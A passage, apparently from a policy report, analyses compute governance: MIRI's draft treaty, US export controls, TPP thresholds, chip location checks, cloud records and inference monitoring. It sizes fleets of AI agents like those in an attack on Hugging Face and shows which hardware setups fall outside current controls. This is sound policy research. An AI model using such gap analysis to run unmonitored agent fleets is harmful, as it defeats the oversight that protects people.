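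The timetable allows more time for smaller clusters because they are harder to find. The coalition would try to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under observation on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The search for clusters between 16 and 100 would take two years. The 48 H200s that could run 700 agents fall in this last range, so finding them could take much longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in days.

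### Objections to so low a limit

Scher and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. On cost, they reply that few individuals own 16 H100s, that large data centres would keep operating and that governments could compensate the owners of smaller clusters. Their reply seems fair for a cloud company, which already has staff to deal with inspectors. But a university department with three servers might have to send them to a distant facility, and would need official approval to move them again. The treaty would also count a broken chip as working until an authority certified its destruction.

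The limit will also affect more people as hardware improves. Seven GB200 chips already exceed it on both counts (own calculation). Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, which would halve the price of the permitted capacity in a little over two and a half years. The treaty would slow this trend by banning research into more efficient AI chips, but the ban would itself be a considerable drawback.

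The draft treaty would also ban research into making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and into training methods designed to avoid monitoring. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their plan but think it necessary because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the hardware limit. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three to give the same protection (own calculation). Ordinary computers would soon need monitoring too, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

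The draft treaty would exempt research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, and would not require approval for training runs below 10^22 operations. The exemption for applications depends on a clear boundary between improving an application and improving the general model underneath it, but researchers often do both at once.

Other advocates of chip governance disagree with the treaty most clearly on privacy. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing from such controls and concentrating on industrial-scale sites, partly to protect personal privacy. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They would limit this danger through international oversight, narrowly defined powers and transparency, and they point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants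 and restrict nuclear research.

They mainly reply that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, a handful of people could gain more power than any government has, and if the system obeyed nobody, everyone might die. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty's drawbacks. Readers who accept that premise may well accept a register of small clusters too. But the same argument doesn't automatically justify searching for individual servers that run open models for fraud or hacking, because those harms are serious but survivable, and finding the servers would require a lower registration threshold and more intrusive searches than the treaty proposes.

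## Export controls, chip location checks and cloud rules

MIRI's draft treaty has no legal force. At the end of 2026, the main rules on AI chips are US export controls, which reach far beyond the United States because American companies design most of the advanced chips. The controls restrict which countries and companies may have chips, but not what the eventual owner runs on them. An American company that buys a server in the United States needs no export licence.

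### What needs a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences. Until November 2026, sellers needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to ship them anywhere for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country.

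The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its export terms for China in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review, under which Nvidia could sell H200s to Chinese customers. According to the bureau's summary of the rule, making the chips must not take factory capacity away from American customers, the buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent tester in the United States must verify the chips' performance.

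RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) cites congressional records showing that officials approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese companies on these terms between December 2025 and May 2026. Those chips would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers (own calculation), though an approval doesn't prove that the chips arrived. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg, December) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

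Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't specify whether this included selling that entity computing time. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly on the assumption that the ban didn't cover such sales. BIS now claims that its rules have prohibited them since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) considers the agency's statements about past deals contestable.

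The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, covers inference as well as training, because its stated aim is to keep restricted companies from getting computing power for "training or running" advanced models. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance.

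National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule works. Data centres that share workloads count as one. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't explain its checks, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping. A data centre operator that later starts serving restricted companies needs a licence for chips it already has. Services that were running before the rule have 90 days to get this licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts.

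Sellers now also need a licence to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the seller files monthly reports on the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with an exception for approved organisations. Some of these countries are starting to count chips themselves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

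The rule also abolished the only US export control written specifically for model weights. That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced.

### Twelve million points

Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's arithmetic:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

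An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,824 points. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations, but each counts half as much, so the score stays the same. Twelve million points is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, the figure The Vanguard USA reports.

TPP is a sensible measure for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, but it doesn't measure how large a model a chip can hold or how fast the chip can read the weights. The table compares four Nvidia chips using the company's specifications (own calculation). Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market.

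| Chip | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips in 12 million TPP | Their combined bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 5,070 | 20,300 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 758 | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 758 | 3,600 TB/s |
| One chip of a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 300 | 2,400 TB/s |

The H100 and H200 have the same score, although the H200 has three-quarters more memory for holding a model and can read the model 43 percent faster. The H20 scores less than a sixth as much as the H100 but has more memory and bandwidth.

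In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued that the controls were out of date, using the H20 as its example. It said the chip was 20 percent better than the H100 at inference and warned that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million of them. The H20 was mostly exempt from the controls because of its low score. The main remaining limit was a ban on using it in supercomputers, which IFP calculated would allow up to about 2,700 H20s per site. A site that size would have nearly twice the combined memory bandwidth of DeepSeek's whole 2025 fleet (own calculation).

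The H20's 20 percent lead closely matches its advantage in bandwidth, so it probably describes decode. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at processing input, which matters for agents that read a lot. If an agent running on a model like K2.6 has 128,000 tokens of context, nine-tenths of it cached, processing the remaining tenth would take about 3 seconds of H100 time or 20 seconds of H20 time (own calculation, at 8 bits and 65 percent of rated speed). The H20 is therefore a good chip for chat with short prompts but a poor one for long agent sessions, unless the operator has other chips to process the input. A control based on bandwidth alone would overrate the H20 for those sessions.

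IFP suggested adding bandwidth to the existing measures, or controlling every data-centre chip that comes with high-bandwidth memory. Shortly after IFP published this, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the H20 exports broke the supercomputer rule. The new data-centre threshold still counts only TPP. It also applies only to chips in the main controlled categories, and IFP placed the H20 outside them. If that classification still holds, H20s in a foreign data centre would not count towards the 12 million points.

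### Earlier thresholds

Two abandoned US rules set different thresholds. The 2023 executive order's reporting threshold was about 100,000 H100s. It applied only to clusters with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The government revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted small orders, usually put at about 1,700 H100s, and the November rule formally removed that exemption.

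The table sets the fleets from the earlier cases against all three lines (own calculation, counting a GB200 chip as 2.5 H100s).

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Against 750 (2026 data-centre rule) | Against 1,700 (small orders) | Against 100,000 (2023 order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 H200s | 8 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 700 agents, long and mostly cached | 110 | 15% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Full fine-tuning of a trillion parameters | 200 | 27% | 12% | 0.2% |
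| DeepSeek's 2025 fleet | 1,814 | 2.4 times | 1.1 times | 2% |
| 30,000 research agents | 4,750 | 6 times | 3 times | 5% |
| A million agents | 157,500 | 210 times | 93 times | 1.6 times |

Of the cases here, the 2023 order would have covered only the million agents. The current rule's size limit is over a hundred times lower, but a restricted company could rent enough GB200 chips to run nearly 5,000 long K2.6 sessions without reaching it (own calculation, assuming 90 percent of the context is cached). That is about seven times the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

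Besides size, the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a criminal group in Europe could rent 2,000 chips without triggering it. It also doesn't cover someone who owns their chips and uses them at home, because there is no data-centre customer to check. The rule mainly addresses Chinese companies competing in AI, as BIS intended.

### Where a chip is

Location checks would show whether a chip stayed at the destination recorded on its export licence. US law may soon require something similar.

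Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that by early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed that year's.

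The Chip Security Act requires less than its name suggests. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic inventory at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea says that this version does not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and that a company's existing security practices can be accepted. Eastland describes the changes since the committee's version as minimal.

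Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection seems sound, since an inventory is much better evidence if the owner doesn't know when it will happen. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too late. If the bill became law in December 2026 with the one-year limit unchanged, some chips could leave the United States without any such mechanism until the end of 2027.

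The strictest option is a signal from the chip itself. IFP describes a method based on delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip answers, and the server measures how long the exchange took:

*greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2*

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 1,000 kilometres away (own calculation). A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but no connection can make it seem closer. Timing the chip's replies to a few servers can usually establish which country it is in. IFP says this needs no new hardware and reveals little about the owner.

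The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that chip tracking was feasible. This account is based on Foster's recollection of private conversations, and Nvidia didn't comment on it.

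Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. At the end of November, the company announced that it would require some customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for US government audits. The requirement applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia made the announcement during a scandal over its links to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal strengthened support in Congress for tighter controls.

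None of this would reveal harmful use in a permitted country. For example, a server that stays in Canada would pass every location check, whatever model it runs. Location checks can make chips harder to obtain outside governed channels, which affects large fleets more than small ones.

### How many chips have already escaped

Estimates of diverted chips are few and rough. The draft treaty estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to acquire over two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon from which it builds its accelerators. These would be enough for about a million of its 910C chips. The 879,868 licensed chips don't count as diverted, because the government approved those sales.

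A fleet of 100 chips would be 0.1 percent of the low smuggling estimate and 0.01 percent of the high one. A fleet of 1,000 would be 1 percent and 0.1 percent (own calculation). The two estimates differ by 900,000 chips, enough for 9,000 fleets of 100. Even a much better national estimate could not show whether a particular group had the hardware to run a frontier model. Investigators need records of individual chips to determine that, and location checks would supply them only for chips that take part.

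### Who is renting, and how much

Many operators would rather rent chips than buy them, and when they rent, the cloud company can see some of what they do. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-level scale: usable now, near-term (engineering work but no basic research), needing research and development, and speculative. Monitoring mechanisms fall at different levels of this scale.

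| Mechanism | What it shows | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | how many chips a customer used, and for how long | usable now |
| Classifying workloads | whether a job looks like AI training | usable now with cooperative customers, otherwise near-term |
| Customer identity checks | who is renting, who owns them and why | near-term |
| Power monitoring | that a site runs large computers | usable now for rough detection, near-term for AI |
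| Operation counters built into chips | how much arithmetic a chip has done | needs research and development |

The easiest records to use each cover only one cloud company and no privately owned chips. Identity checks have a similar weakness, because if one company rejects a customer, that customer can go to another.

Ansari cites a proposal under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data. The method suits training runs. An H100 running at half its rated 16-bit speed takes about 5.6 million hours to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger extra duties in the EU. But six H200 servers, which could hold 700 agents, would use about 1,000 chip-hours over the 21 hours of the main attack on Hugging Face, or about 0.02% of the H100 total (own calculation).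 A warning set low enough to catch the attack would also go off for a great many ordinary customers.

In published tests, workload classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But running an open model isn't training, and a harmful session can use a chip in the same way as a harmless one. The amount of power used can also fail to distinguish training from running a model. Ansari's example of a distinctive training profile is BLOOM, an open model from 2022 whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as one GB200 rack and its cooling use when running a model at full load (own calculation).

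Built-in counters would cover private chips as well. In one design, small security blocks spread across the chip hold a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. A second design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A third uses counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built those counters to find software faults and the owner can access them.

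Even a perfect counter would need a limit suited to inference. The draft treaty requires approval for training at 10^22 operations. If the counter stopped a cluster at that point, K2.6 could already have made about 500 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack (own calculation, assuming no caching). A lower limit would also interrupt legitimate users, unless they could easily renew their allowance.

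### Chips already sold

Governments can't easily modify a chip after its sale, though they can still change the rules that apply to it. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work had begun in 2026, metering would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034 (own calculation). The table shows which measures apply to older hardware.

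| Measure | Chips already sold | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | only when an owner re-exports or transfers them | yes, if exported |
| 2026 data-centre rule | yes, if the data centre starts serving restricted companies | yes, if exported |
| Chip Security Act, as drafted in March 2026 | only when an owner re-exports or transfers them | yes, if exported |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | probably, at foreign neoclouds that install it | yes, at the same companies |
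| Cloud records and identity checks | yes, if rented out | yes, if rented out |
| New built-in counters | no | yes |

These rules apply least to a server that its owner already has, keeps in the same country and doesn't rent out, such as the eight-H200 server that can run K2.6. These servers will gradually become outdated, but the efficiency gains described earlier may keep them useful for years.

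New legislation would mostly extend the controls on restricted countries. The AI Overwatch Act, also attached to the defence bill, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and GB200, to China for at least 18 months, and it has provisions on remote access. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a separate bill, passed by the House, that would let the Commerce Department license remote access. The department could then regulate chip rentals even if no chip was sold or shipped, which would be much better suited to regulating inference than a power tied to shipments.

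### Rules for inference itself

Most existing compute thresholds apply to training a model, not to running it. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations counts only training, so a person who downloads the finished model and runs a thousand agents adds nothing to that total. A second taxonomy, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), finds that the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach don't address inference either.

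It rates another 20 mechanisms for governing a model while people use it. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, meaning at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production. This test is fairly generous, because a provider can have the technology without using it in a way a regulator could rely on. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

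The ratings depend heavily on who controls the machine. Ansari distinguishes four possible adversaries: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user who sends requests, and anyone who fine-tunes it. The mechanisms work best when the deployer cooperates and the user has limited means, and none is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into the model, although checks in the surrounding service can remain in place.

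Someone who runs a model outside governed channels both deploys and uses it, and often fine-tunes it too. No cooperative company stands between the person and the model, so mechanisms that are ready for commercial services may be useless here. Ansari acknowledges this limit, noting that the ratings come from major commercial providers and that private use of open models is treated as a gap in coverage.

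In commercial services, identity checks are harder for inference than for training. A training customer usually reserves many chips for weeks, so the cloud company has time to ask who they are. Inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Checking each customer would be manageable but would establish only the customer's identity.

To find misuse, somebody also has to look at what users ask the model. A common objection to controlling misuse through computing power is therefore that the same chips and the same amount of computation can serve a harmful or a harmless purpose, so the controls become useful only when they turn into surveillance. Ansari makes the related point that monitoring each request affects privacy far more than monitoring each training run.

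Epoch AI put ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at about 4 billion messages a day. If an automated check wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, an invented but fairly low rate, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms a day (own calculation). The company would have to either have people read many private conversations or act on the flags without human review.

The objection is weaker for hosted services than for private hardware. Anthropic already checks requests for abuse, which is how it found the 2025 espionage campaign, and its customers know that their text passes through someone else's computers. Requiring the same checks on every privately owned server would be much more intrusive, comparable to inspecting what people do on their own computers. Applying the rule only above a high size threshold would spare most people, but it would also exempt single servers, which are enough for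 many harmful tasks.
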